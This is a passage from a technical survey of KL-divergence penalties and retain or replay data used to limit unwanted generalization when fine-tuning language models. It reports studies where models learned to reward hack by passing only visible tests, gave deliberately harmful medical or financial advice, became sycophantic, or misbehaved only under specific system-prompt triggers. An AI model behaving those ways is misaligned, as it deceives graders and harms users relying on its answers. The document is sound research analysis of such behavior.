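|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit appears (0.001 to 0.10) | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.099 | 0.424 |
| Habit disappears (0.10 to 0.001) | 0.367 | 0.100 | −0.099 | −0.005 |

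Reverse KL pushes against a new habit about four times as strongly as forward KL does, but it pushes to restore a lost habit only about a twentieth as strongly. As the probability of the old habit approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds about 0.105. A developer worried about new habits, such as mentioning goblins, therefore has reason to prefer reverse KL, while one worried about losing careful medical answers has reason to prefer forward KL.

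Reverse KL gives a weak signal for teaching a model behavior it lacks. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned by matching a teacher's token probabilities. On news facts it did not know beforehand, it reached 38.00% accuracy with forward KL and 11.00% with reverse KL. The gap was narrower on tool use, where the model scored 34.02% before training and reached 66.30% with forward KL and 55.67% with reverse KL. A model trained with a KL anchor starts with its old behavior intact, so this weakness matters only after it has lost some of that behavior.

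Forward KL over whole answers requires answers from the reference model, which can generate them all before training starts. Reverse KL requires answers from the model being trained, which has to generate new ones as its weights change. This makes reverse KL slow in supervised training, but it adds little computation in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues accordingly used forward KL in their supervised experiments and reverse KL in reinforcement learning.

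The penalty covers different situations depending on which model wrote the text. A forward penalty uses the reference model's answers. In the goblin example, only one in a thousand of these contains a goblin, so the penalty rarely covers what the tuned model writes after mentioning one. A reverse penalty uses the tuned model's own answers, one in ten of which contains a goblin, so it also covers what follows the goblin in those answers.

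*Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, gives code for the reverse penalty. The trained model writes an answer, both models score it, and the difference between the two log-probabilities estimates the divergence. This needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, whereas the alternative compares the full distributions at each position. It is easy to get the direction wrong in code because PyTorch's KL function averages over its second argument, while the formula puts that distribution first.

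Lambert also reports that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training minimizes a forward KL divergence, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse one. Both divergences measure how far the model is from the new behavior it is supposed to learn. An anchor instead measures how far the model is from its old version, so the finding does not settle which direction works better for an anchor.

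### Replay as a sampled penalty

Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL shows how the penalty relates to self-generated retain data. Over whole answers y to a prompt x,

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ_y p₀(y | x) · log p₀(y | x) − Σ_y p₀(y | x) · log p_θ(y | x)

The first sum involves only the reference model, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average cross-entropy on answers sampled from the reference model, added up over the tokens of each answer. Rearranging gives

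cross-entropy on self-generated answers = forward KL + a constant

The constant is the entropy of the reference model, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are. In the goblin example, the cross-entropy is 0.108 nats and the entropy is 0.008, so the forward KL is 0.100. Since a constant has no gradient, minimizing the cross-entropy moves the weights the same way on average as minimizing the forward KL. Marek and colleagues give the same derivation and describe replay as a Monte Carlo estimate of the penalty, meaning an estimate based on random samples.

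The equivalence lets us compare anchoring strength with a proportion of retain data. If self-generated examples carry a share p of the weight in a mixed loss, their weight relative to the persona data is λ = p/(1 − p). A share of 20% corresponds to λ = 0.25, and 50% to λ = 1.

A full KL penalty uses the same saved answers but gets more information from each position. Suppose that at one position the trained model gives both "goblin" and "example" a probability of 0.10, while the reference model gives "goblin" 0.001 and "example" 0.10. The saved answer continues with a third word, "problem". Cross-entropy raises "problem" and pushes down the other two equally, because the saved answer doesn't show that "example" was also a normal continuation. The full KL penalty pushes down "goblin" and leaves "example" alone.

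Over many samples, the two methods give the same result, because "example" appears in a tenth of them. But replay is noisier at each step, and it keeps changing the weights even where the two models already match. This noise can matter when there are few retain examples or the batches are small.

Matching full distributions has worked only slightly better than training on sampled tokens when the answers come from the model itself. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, general ability fell by an average of 2.4 points with full distributions and 3.1 points with sampled tokens. Marek and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for the KL penalty in a 205-million-parameter model, and they attribute that advantage to noise and small batches.

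Matching the reference model's full distributions helps much more when the model didn't write the retain text itself. In Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment, a KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting even on the OLMo text, which had made forgetting worse when used as ordinary retain data. Cross-entropy trains the model to predict the words in the text, whereas the KL penalty uses those words only as context and takes its targets from the reference model. In principle, a persona developer could therefore use existing conversations as retain text without teaching the model their style, although the experiment measured only general knowledge and didn't test style.

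### Where to apply the penalty

A developer can apply the penalty to the trait prompts themselves, to prompts on other topics, or to prompts under a different system prompt.

Computing the penalty on the trait prompts requires no additional data. But at each position in a playful answer, the persona loss raises the probability of the playful word while the penalty pulls it back toward its old value, so the model ends up between the two. The further the target trait is from the old behavior, the more the penalty interferes with learning it. Kaczér and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless task, algebra in which the usual operator symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30.00% accuracy on the easiest altered version, while fine-tuning with a penalty of λ = 0.1 reached 0.00%. On the Faroese reading questions, however, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.55%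 with it and 41.60% without it.

The same penalty worked fairly well against emergent misalignment. After training on harmful medical advice with the penalty, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 1.58% of general questions, compared with 19.75% without it. The model also learned less from the data, giving misaligned answers to 35.77% of medical questions, compared with 51.73% without the penalty.

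Evidence conflicts on whether staying close to the reference model on trait prompts protects other behavior. Lambert summarizes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting of old tasks almost perfectly (R² = 0.96). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea on two chat models that were learning new facts. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on a biomedical dataset, divergence often correlated negatively with forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation rests on only six models, so neither result is firm. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes a theoretical bound from Shenfeld and colleagues that instead uses the earlier task's prompts. For small updates, it limits forgetting of that task to a constant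 times the divergence on those prompts, which favors measuring divergence on prompts where the old behavior matters.

*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports poor results from a reverse KL penalty on task data. Its experiments fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions and applied the penalty to the dataset's answers, at strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities. Although the formula was reverse KL, the text came from the dataset, so the penalty never covered what the trained model itself would write.

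Shi and colleagues compared placements directly, with λ fixed at 0.25. Their training data were harmless questions and short answers about biomedicine and engineering. The table shows results averaged across three models and two subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase.

| Text under the penalty | Change in IFEval score | Average decline on five general tests |
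|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 points | 28.1 points |
| The new questions and their answers | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text the model generated without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | about −3 | 2.4 |

Most of the damage was to the model's style of answering. The median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with the short training answers, while MMLU scores barely moved. When asked for a letter to a friend about voting, the model wrote a single sentence. Penalizing changes on the new questions did little to prevent this, presumably because those questions call for short answers anyway. The comparison somewhat favors general instructions because the researchers tuned λ for that method. A stronger penalty on the new questions might have prevented more of the damage.

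Applying the penalty to other topics keeps it from conflicting directly with the trait. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a model this way to give bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of harmful medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, it gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

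The retain text was designed to closely resemble the training data. GPT-4o received each medical question with its good and bad answers and wrote a parallel example in another field, such as finance. The KL penalty was then applied to a mixture of the good and bad answers in these new examples. Bad financial advice is useful context for the penalty because it allows a comparison with the reference model's predictions partway through a harmful answer, a point the reference model's own answers seldom reach. Training on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy would teach the model to give bad financial advice.

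The retain set can also be much smaller and less closely matched. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied a KL penalty to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. In a separate experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on harmless arithmetic data that made it sycophantic, and applied the penalty only to conversations in which a user named the wrong capital city. They found that such narrow sets may mainly protect behavior on related subjects.

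If a persona has its own system prompt, as ChatGPT's Nerdy does, the developer can train the trait under that prompt and apply the penalty under the default one. The same question can then appear in the data for both, because the system prompt determines whether the model should answer playfully or plainly. Zhao and colleagues call this persona-preserving regularization. In one test, they trained models to mention goblins, a harmless habit, under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They applied the penalty only when there was no added system prompt. The last two columns average over many other system prompts, including ones for a noir detective and a merchant.

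| Model | Goblins under the training prompt, no penalty | With penalty | Goblins under other prompts, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |

The model learned the habit at least as well under the habit's own prompt, and the habit nearly disappeared elsewhere, even under system prompts the penalty never covered. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every system prompt, so preserving that persona also protects behavior under the other prompts.

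Training Llama on harmful data, in this case risky financial advice, with a fixed session number as the system prompt produced a similar result. Under other prompts, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 48.8% to 3.3%. With the session number present, they rose from 57.1% to 68.8%. The method is unsuitable for a company that wants the trait in its default assistant, because the penalty would then work against the trait.

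### Where the method came from

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used a closely related penalty for image classifiers. Before training on a new task, they recorded the original network's label probabilities for each new image. They then trained the network on the new labels, while a second loss term kept its old-task outputs close to the recorded ones. This term flattened the probabilities slightly to give unlikely labels more weight, but other reasonable similarity measures worked almost as well.

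This amounts to placing the penalty on the new task's inputs, and it preserved the old abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Li and Hoiem's networks had separate output layers for the old and new tasks, so keeping the old labels did not directly conflict with learning the new ones. A language model uses the same output layer for both, which may be why the approach transfers poorly when a persona changes the answer.

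In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control, a technique from control theory, to models that generate sequences. They first trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory. The rules captured only part of what makes music good, so the researchers kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the network being trained for diverging from it, as measured by reverse KL. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The penalty later became standard in reinforcement learning for chat models, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

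The version closest to the combined loss comes from research on model editing. An edit changes a specific output, such as an outdated fact, and should affect other inputs as little as possible. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) traces this requirement, called locality, to a 2020 method called Editable Training. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) enforces locality with a forward KL penalty between the original and edited models on unrelated inputs. Calculating the KL exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so the method compares the two models only at the tokens of one answer from a dataset.

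## Mixed data and KL penalties tested on the same tasks

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each compared retain data with a KL penalty on the same tasks. The KL penalty protected the model clearly better in the two studies that trained on deliberately harmful medical advice. The methods performed equally in the third, which taught models a harmless habit and a way of cheating on coding tests. The medical results differ from what a developer might expect, since replay on self-generated answers approximates a forward KL penalty and should therefore protect a model about equally well. The failures of retain data in those studies also conflict with the finding of Kaczér and colleagues that a small amount of it prevents most emergent misalignment.

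### Bad advice about medicine only

Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted to know why training on bad medical advice makes a model misbehave in general, so they tried to build a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. The data covered twelve medical topics. They trained on ten and tested with new questions from all twelve.

After ordinary training, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried mixing in good advice from other fields. The model still became generally misaligned with only one bad medical example for every five good examples. General misalignment fell to zero at a ratio of 1 to 12, but the model then gave bad advice on fewer than 5% of medical questions. They found no mixture that kept the bad medical advice and removed the general misalignment.

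Training with the KL penalty produced bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. However, the two methods did not use identical text, because the penalty was also applied to bad answers in the other fields, which the data mixture had to leave out.

A KL penalty that is too weak can appear to work. With weaker penalties, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general behavior, but too weakly for it to show. With stronger penalties, scaling up the weights did not produce general misalignment.

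The researchers also compared the narrow models with generally misaligned ones. The general models reached a lower loss on the bad medical advice with smaller changes to the weights, and random noise in the trained weights hurt them less. This helps explain why ordinary training leads to general misalignment, and the narrow models became generally misaligned once the researchers removed the penalty. However, the general models' KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow models, even on medical questions.

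One hypothesis from the discussion under the post is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions and has a high loss on those it misses. Suppose a model that gives bad advice everywhere assigns a probability of 0.50 to each token of the training answers, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model might assign 0.52 on the 98% of questions it recognizes as medical and 0.001 on the remaining 2%. Its loss is lower on the questions it recognizes, but its average loss is higher, at 0.78.

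Good advice from other fields should reverse that ranking, because a model that gives bad advice everywhere would assign it low probability. If the general model assigns a probability of 0.10 to each token of the good answers and the narrow model assigns 0.52, the narrow model has the lower loss once good advice makes up about 5% of the data. These numbers are illustrative, but they make it surprising that a mixture with five good examples for each bad one failed. The post reports no training losses for the mixtures, so it is unclear whether the general model still had the lower loss or training did not reach the narrow one.

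Training without any penalty for many passes over very few examples also produced narrow models. About 4 unique examples worked for a rank-1 LoRA adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Seven methods with about 300 examples

Turner, Soligo and colleagues could generate as much retain text as they wanted. Azarbal and colleagues asked what a developer can do with a small set that doesn't cover all the situations where spillover might appear. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and allowed themselves about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, drawn from a set with 221 unique ones. They compared seven methods:

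| Method | How it limits spillover |
|---|---|
| Mixed data | Trains on the 300 examples along with the medical data, at normal or increased weight |
| KL penalty | Penalizes divergence from the reference model on the examples |
| Representation constraint | Penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the examples, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each medical update that lies along the gradient for the examples |
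| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains the model to favor the better of two answers more strongly than the reference model does |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter's changes onto directions computed from the difference between a base model and its aligned version |
| O-LoRA | Trains separate adapters for the medical data and the examples, and keeps their directions orthogonal |

A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so the researchers counted anything under 80 as misaligned. They measured trait uptake as the rate of misaligned answers to medical questions, and spillover with the general questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment.

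Mixing in the examples at normal weight slightly lowered general alignment. Increasing their weight raised it, but the model then learned less of the bad medical advice. Every method traded one goal against the other to some extent. The KL penalty and DPO offered the best combinations, and longer training with the penalty improved the tradeoff further. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods on the plot, though a developer can apply it after training. O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off the plot. Results varied little between repeated runs, so the gap between mixing and the penalty is unlikely to be due to chance.

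DPO's good result doesn't show that ordinary retain data can work as well. Each DPO example includes a worse answer to avoid, and the loss compares the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's. DPO therefore uses information that a plain data mixture lacks, even when the total number of samples is the same.

Comparing increased weight with the penalty is more informative. Increasing the weight on the examples adds their cross-entropy to the loss, while the penalty adds the KL divergence. The two would be almost equivalent if the reference model had written the answers. Azarbal and colleagues used reverse KL, so the two would not have matched exactly, but a large gap between them would still be strange.

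A commenter who raised this point asked where the answers came from, and one of the researchers replied that the model had not written them. Under this explanation, the model learned patterns peculiar to the dataset in the mixed runs, while the KL penalty used the same text to keep the model's probabilities close to their original values.

The reply also mentioned a second problem, which was that some of the example answers were not especially aligned. They came from a preference dataset, where the preferred answer only has to be better than its rival. A model that imitated them could score below 80 even without any medical training. The reader suggested training on these examples alone to see whether they caused misalignment, and the researcher agreed that repeating the comparison with answers sampled from the reference model would be valuable. Neither the study nor the discussion reports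 results from these experiments, so it is unclear whether the penalty beat retain data in general or only badly chosen answers.

### Replay and KL with the same source of answers

The supervised experiments by Zhao and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison. They applied a forward KL penalty in the default condition, where no system prompt was added, and also tried replaying answers sampled from the original model in that condition.

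They taught models either to mention goblins or to reward hack, exploiting the way an answer is graded instead of doing the task. In one training example, the user asks for a function that recognizes palindromes and lists the tests it must pass, and the answer checks only for those exact inputs. At test time, a program counted as reward hacking if it passed the visible test but failed hidden ones.

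| Model and behavior | Prompt | No protection | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | Training prompt | 56.0% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| | Other prompts | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | Training prompt | 60.1% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| | Other prompts | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | Training prompt | 69.0% | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| | Other prompts | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
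| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | Training prompt | 87.9% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| | Other prompts | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

Replay and the penalty never differ by more than 1.5 percentage points under the other prompts. The largest difference is under the training prompt, where Qwen hacked more often with replay than with the penalty. Reward hacking was harder to confine than goblins, especially in Llama, which still hacked on about a quarter of the problems under other prompts with either method.

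The near tie fits the theory that replay is a sampled version of the penalty, and it supports the explanation that outside answers made the mixed data less effective in the work of Azarbal and colleagues. But the experiments also differ in how clearly the training data marks when to show the new behavior. Zhao and colleagues always paired the behavior with one system prompt, while a model trained on bad medical advice has only the subject of the question to go by. Learning to respond to a fixed prompt may be much easier than learning which questions are medical, and replay might do worse on the harder problem.

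That study tested a KL penalty on harmful advice, but not replay. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, with each of four triggers as the system prompt: a random code, a date, an unusual persona and a session number. With the KL penalty, the average rate of misaligned answers to general questions under other prompts fell from 41.5% to 3.1%. With the trigger present, the average barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.7%.

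### The conflict with the 5% result

Kaczér and colleagues got much better results from mixing than either medical study. When they added general examples equal to 5% of the harmful data, misaligned answers to general questions fell by 68 to 95%, depending on the model and the field.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They also trained models on recipes that contained poison whenever the dish included fish or seafood. When 10 to 30% of the recipes were poisonous and the rest were harmless, the models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

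The table compares the mixtures. Amounts are retain examples per harmful example, except for Azarbal and colleagues.

| Study | Retain prompts | Source of answers | Amount | Effect on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Requests for advice in other fields | GPT-4o | 5 | Still misaligned |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Helpful, honest and harmless examples | Preference dataset | About 300 examples in total | No improvement |
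| Kaczér and colleagues | Wide range of requests | Dataset or reference model | 0.05 | 68 to 95% less misalignment |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code | Chat requests | GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | At most 2.1% misaligned |
| Dubiński and colleagues, recipes | Recipes without fish | Synthetic recipes | 2.3 to 9 | None misaligned |

The amount of retain data cannot explain the conflict. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a hundred times as much retain data per harmful example as Kaczér and colleagues and still saw general misalignment. The 5% setting used 270 examples, close to the roughly 300 that had no effect in Azarbal and colleagues' work.

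**Source of the answers.** Self-generated answers may explain why replay tied with KL in one study and plain mixing lost in another, but they don't explain why mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues, who tested both the dataset's answers and the model's own on the same prompts. With 5% retain data, misalignment in the 7B model differed by no more than 0.25 percentage points between the two sources in all four harmful fields. In the 32B model, the difference was always under one point. The source mainly affected coherence.

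The insecure-code mixtures are a rougher check. GPT-4.1 wrote the chat answers for both models, so GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers and GPT-4o on outside ones. Dubiński and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because they expected a model's own answers to work better, yet GPT-4o had the lower ceiling on the standard questions. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that outside answers make mixing fail.

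The content of the answers may matter more than who wrote them. Kaczér and colleagues used a dataset in which a model responds well to harmless requests, whereas some of Azarbal and colleagues' examples were only better than a bad alternative. Poor content can't explain the result of the other medical study, though, because the added answers there were good advice. No study varied the quality of the answers while keeping the prompts fixed.

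**The breadth of the prompts** is an explanation with more support. Kaczér and colleagues drew a random sample of requests on many subjects, and Dubiński and colleagues used varied chat requests in the code experiment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues added only advice in other fields, which is much narrower than the general questions they tested. Mixing worked better when Azarbal and colleagues replaced their examples with a more diverse safety dataset, but the answers and the number of examples also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

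The recipe experiment is evidence against breadth as a full explanation, because general misalignment disappeared even though the retain data was very narrow. Large commercial models may separate the poisonous recipes from everything else more easily than a small open model separates medicine from finance. "Contains fish" is also a simpler rule than "is a medical question". Testing breadth properly would require training the same model on the same harmful dataset twice, once with narrow retain prompts and once with an equal number of broad ones, with one model answering all the retain prompts.

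Kaczér and colleagues called an answer misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, whereas Azarbal and colleagues set the alignment threshold at 80. A mixture that raised terrible answers to a mediocre 60 would therefore reduce measured misalignment under the first rule but not the second. Neither study rescored its answers with the other's threshold. The studies also used different judges, GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-4.1-nano in the other.

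The conflict is also partly about how much misalignment counts as failure. Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted a model with no general misalignment. With 5% retain data, the 32B model of Kaczér and colleagues still gave misaligned answers to 11.33% of general questions after medical training. This was a large improvement on 35.42%, but still too high for the model to count as narrow.

The coherence rule hides a further difference because it excludes incoherent answers from the misalignment count, even though they are also an unwanted change. Adding the misaligned and incoherent answers gives the total share of general answers that went wrong. These are the totals for the 7B model, compared with 1.16% before training.

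| Harmful training data | No protection | 5% retain data, dataset answers | 5% retain data, self-generated answers | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 23.00% | 15.16% | 11.92% | 1.00% |
| Legal advice | 47.96% | 22.30% | 17.08% | 4.46% |
| Medical advice | 30.96% | 17.75% | 13.67% | 2.12% |
| Security advice | 45.63% | 27.43% | 18.35% | 3.83% |

By this count, the penalty protected general behavior far better than 5% retain data did, in line with both medical studies. It also reduced trait uptake much more. Harmful answers in the training field fell to between 38 and 69% of their unprotected rate, while retain data left them almost unchanged. But Kaczér and colleagues applied this penalty to the harmful examples. They did not test one on the general prompts they used as retain data, the comparison most relevant to the conflict.

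After fine-tuning, a model may behave badly only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In the runs with 90% insecure code, 25.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 43.3% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Standard questions would not have revealed any of this misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues asked each general question in three formats, including a code-like template that resembles the insecure-code data, but reported only the combined results. They don't report asking general questions with cues from the legal, medical or security data, so the 5% mixtures may have left some misalignment of this kind in those fields.

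Response length is another possible cue. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. That experiment tried to repair models that were already misaligned, so it doesn't show that length had the same effect in the 5% mixtures. It does fit one contrast between the studies, which is that the other-field examples of Turner, Soligo and colleagues closely resembled the medical ones and so would leave a model few differences in form to use, while general chat answers differ from harmful advice in many ways besides being harmless. Nobody has tested whether matching the lengths would weaken the 5% result.

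Adapter size is a less likely cause. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mostly trained one layer out of 48, which might leave too little capacity to learn an exception for medicine, but they report similar results with adapters on every layer.

### When the trait is supposed to spread

In the medical comparisons, methods score better if they confine a trait to one subject. A persona usually has to appear on every subject, so a penalty that limits all generalization could do more harm than good. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier tests in *Inoculation Adapters*. A KL penalty on varied prompts from outside the task opposes every change on those prompts, so it looks strong whenever the test counts any change as spillover.

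They built nine tasks in which the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and either could generalize. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French on any subject without becoming misaligned. Other wanted traits included citing academic references and stating the confidence level of an answer. These two traits are closer to ordinary persona training than bad medical advice is. The unwanted traits included sycophancy and hate speech.

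The KL penalty used neutral conversations from a public dataset, and the researchers picked the best of three strengths for each task. It still gave the worst overall tradeoff of the four existing methods they compared. The confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Mixed data was not one of the four methods, so the study doesn't show whether retain data would have done better. Replay on the same conversations would probably have had the same weakness, because its answers would also be in English, without references or stated confidence. To keep a trait that should appear everywhere, a developer would need retain answers that already show it. The reference model's own answers and probabilities can't provide those unless something in the prompt calls for the trait.

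## Which retain data protect which behaviors

A retain set protects a model's behavior on the set's own prompts and some of its behavior on similar prompts. Researchers disagree about whether similarity in subject, wording, chat template or the model's internal activations matters most. Most of their work concerns refusals of harmful requests or the deliberate removal of facts, and little of it involved training personas.

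### Why coverage matters

Let δ be the change in the weights since fine-tuning began. The KL penalty has its minimum at δ = 0, so for small changes it grows with the square of δ:

penalty ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in the weights. For a penalty on retain prompts,

F = average of g gᵀ, where g = ∇ log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ₀)

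The average is over every position in the retain text and over tokens v drawn from the reference model at that position. Since g·δ is roughly the change in a token's log-probability, the penalty is half the average squared change in log-probability. Forward and reverse KL are equal under this approximation. The penalty is zero for any weight change that leaves the probabilities on the retain text unchanged, however much it changes the answers to other prompts.

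Suppose a model can change in only two directions. Moving by a along the first changes its answers about medicine, and moving by b along the second changes how it responds when a user says something false. If all the retain prompts are about medicine, F might have 4 as its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is then 2a², whatever the value of b.

Suppose that any move with a + b = 1 fits the persona data. Ordinary training would move equally in both directions and stop at a = b = 0.5. With a strong penalty, training would end near a = 0 and b = 1. The medical answers would stay almost the same, but the response to false claims would change about twice as much as without the penalty.

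If half the retain prompts were corrections of false claims, both diagonal entries of F might be 2, and the penalty would be a² + b². Every way of fitting the persona data would then be penalized. A real model has billions of weights, so there is often another direction that fits the data with little penalty, but moving in that direction may change other behavior that the retain set leaves out.

Directions in a real model also overlap. For example, a single retain token with g = (2, 1) gives a penalty of ½(2a + b)², which is zero when a = −0.5 and b = 1, even though both behaviors have changed. One example penalizes only one combination of changes, so several different examples are needed to keep a behavior from changing.

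The same argument applies to replay on self-generated answers, since it approximates the forward KL penalty.

### Sycophancy learned from correct arithmetic

Azarbal and colleagues studied coverage with harmless data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it on greatest-common-divisor problems in two formats. The user either asked for the answer or proposed one and asked whether it was right. The proposed answer was always correct, so the assistant always agreed, and the dataset had no examples of how to respond to a mistake.

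The training improved the model's arithmetic, including modulo operations, which the data never mention explicitly. It also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it more often confirmed a user's wrong answer to questions it answered correctly when asked plainly. This increase occurred on questions about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, and was larger for mathematics than for capitals or medicine.

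In the main retain set, the assistant corrects users who name the wrong capital city. A KL penalty on these conversations and a constraint on the model's activations both looked promising. Gradient projection gave the best balance between arithmetic and resistance to sycophancy. This ranking is uncertain because the results varied widely across six training seeds.

Azarbal and colleagues also tried retain data on more distant subjects, including capital cities, but only corrections of wrong greatest common divisors kept the model from confirming wrong ones. They call the link between protection and distance in meaning anecdotal.

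The retain data that worked fixed a gap in the training set, in which every user was right. A developer who notices this gap can add some users who are wrong. Retain data would be more valuable if it prevented spillover that nobody had foreseen, but the result here is discouraging. Although the capital-city conversations showed a user being corrected, this behavior did not carry over to arithmetic.

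### One trigger word or five

Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy task to study distance in meaning more directly. The model was given a point and a trigger word and had to name a color. There were 15 triggers in each of seven categories: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods and random strings. One rule set the color for the six categories of real words, and another set it for random strings. After training on 12 triggers per category, the model was 100% accurate, even on new points and unseen triggers.

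The researchers then reversed the colors for positive emotions and fine-tuned the model on nine such triggers. It learned the new colors, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

Adding 20 data points for a single trigger from another category recovered very little of the lost accuracy. The model gave the right colors for that word but usually failed on other words in the same category. Random strings were an exception, because adding one string recovered much of the lost accuracy on unseen strings. With five triggers from one category, accuracy also began to rise in categories with no retain data.

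Accuracy rose most slowly on negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the edited one, even as the researchers added more triggers from that category. The improvement rarely spread to other categories. Based on the Fisher argument, the reason may be that if the model handles "joyful" and "sad" with nearly the same weights, few changes can fit the new rule for one without affecting the other.

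If persona training works like the toy task, the behavior closest to the target trait needs the most retain data. A model trained to be encouraging might need many examples of frank criticism to stay frank, but only a few arithmetic examples to keep adding correctly. But the toy task involves no character and tests only one small model.

### Similar subjects or similar questions

Research on machine unlearning compares retain sets more systematically. Unlearning aims to make a model forget chosen facts and keep everything else, so the developer has to decide which other facts to protect. These comparisons measure factual recall and involve no persona training.

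Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget facts about ten prominent people and tested its memory of three kinds of related facts. If the model has to forget when J. K. Rowling was born, a question about Mark Twain is related by profession, one about the actress Emma Watson by association, and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" by wording. Chang and Lee measured similarity of wording by masking the names and counting the character edits needed to turn one question into another.

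Performance fell most on questions with similar wording under all four unlearning methods, while the sets matched by profession and association did about equally well. Performance fell even further on questions that matched in both wording and subject. A second test, on fictitious authors, confirmed the effect of wording.

Chang and Lee then used each set as retain data, with either cross-entropy or a KL penalty. Similarly worded questions best protected other questions of that form, outperforming the other two retain sets by an average of 14.7 percentage points with cross-entropy and 7.35 points with the KL penalty. In many cases they also protected the other kinds of facts as well as or better than retain data chosen by profession or association. The smaller advantage under the KL penalty suggests that the penalty depends less on a well-chosen retain set.

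In a related experiment, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions to see which questions restored the forgotten names. Questions asking for other authors' full names restored them consistently better than questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations. In one setting, the name questions restored the names after a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none. The name questions also had internal representations and gradients closer to those of the forgotten questions. This fits the Fisher argument that training on one prompt affects another when their gradients align.

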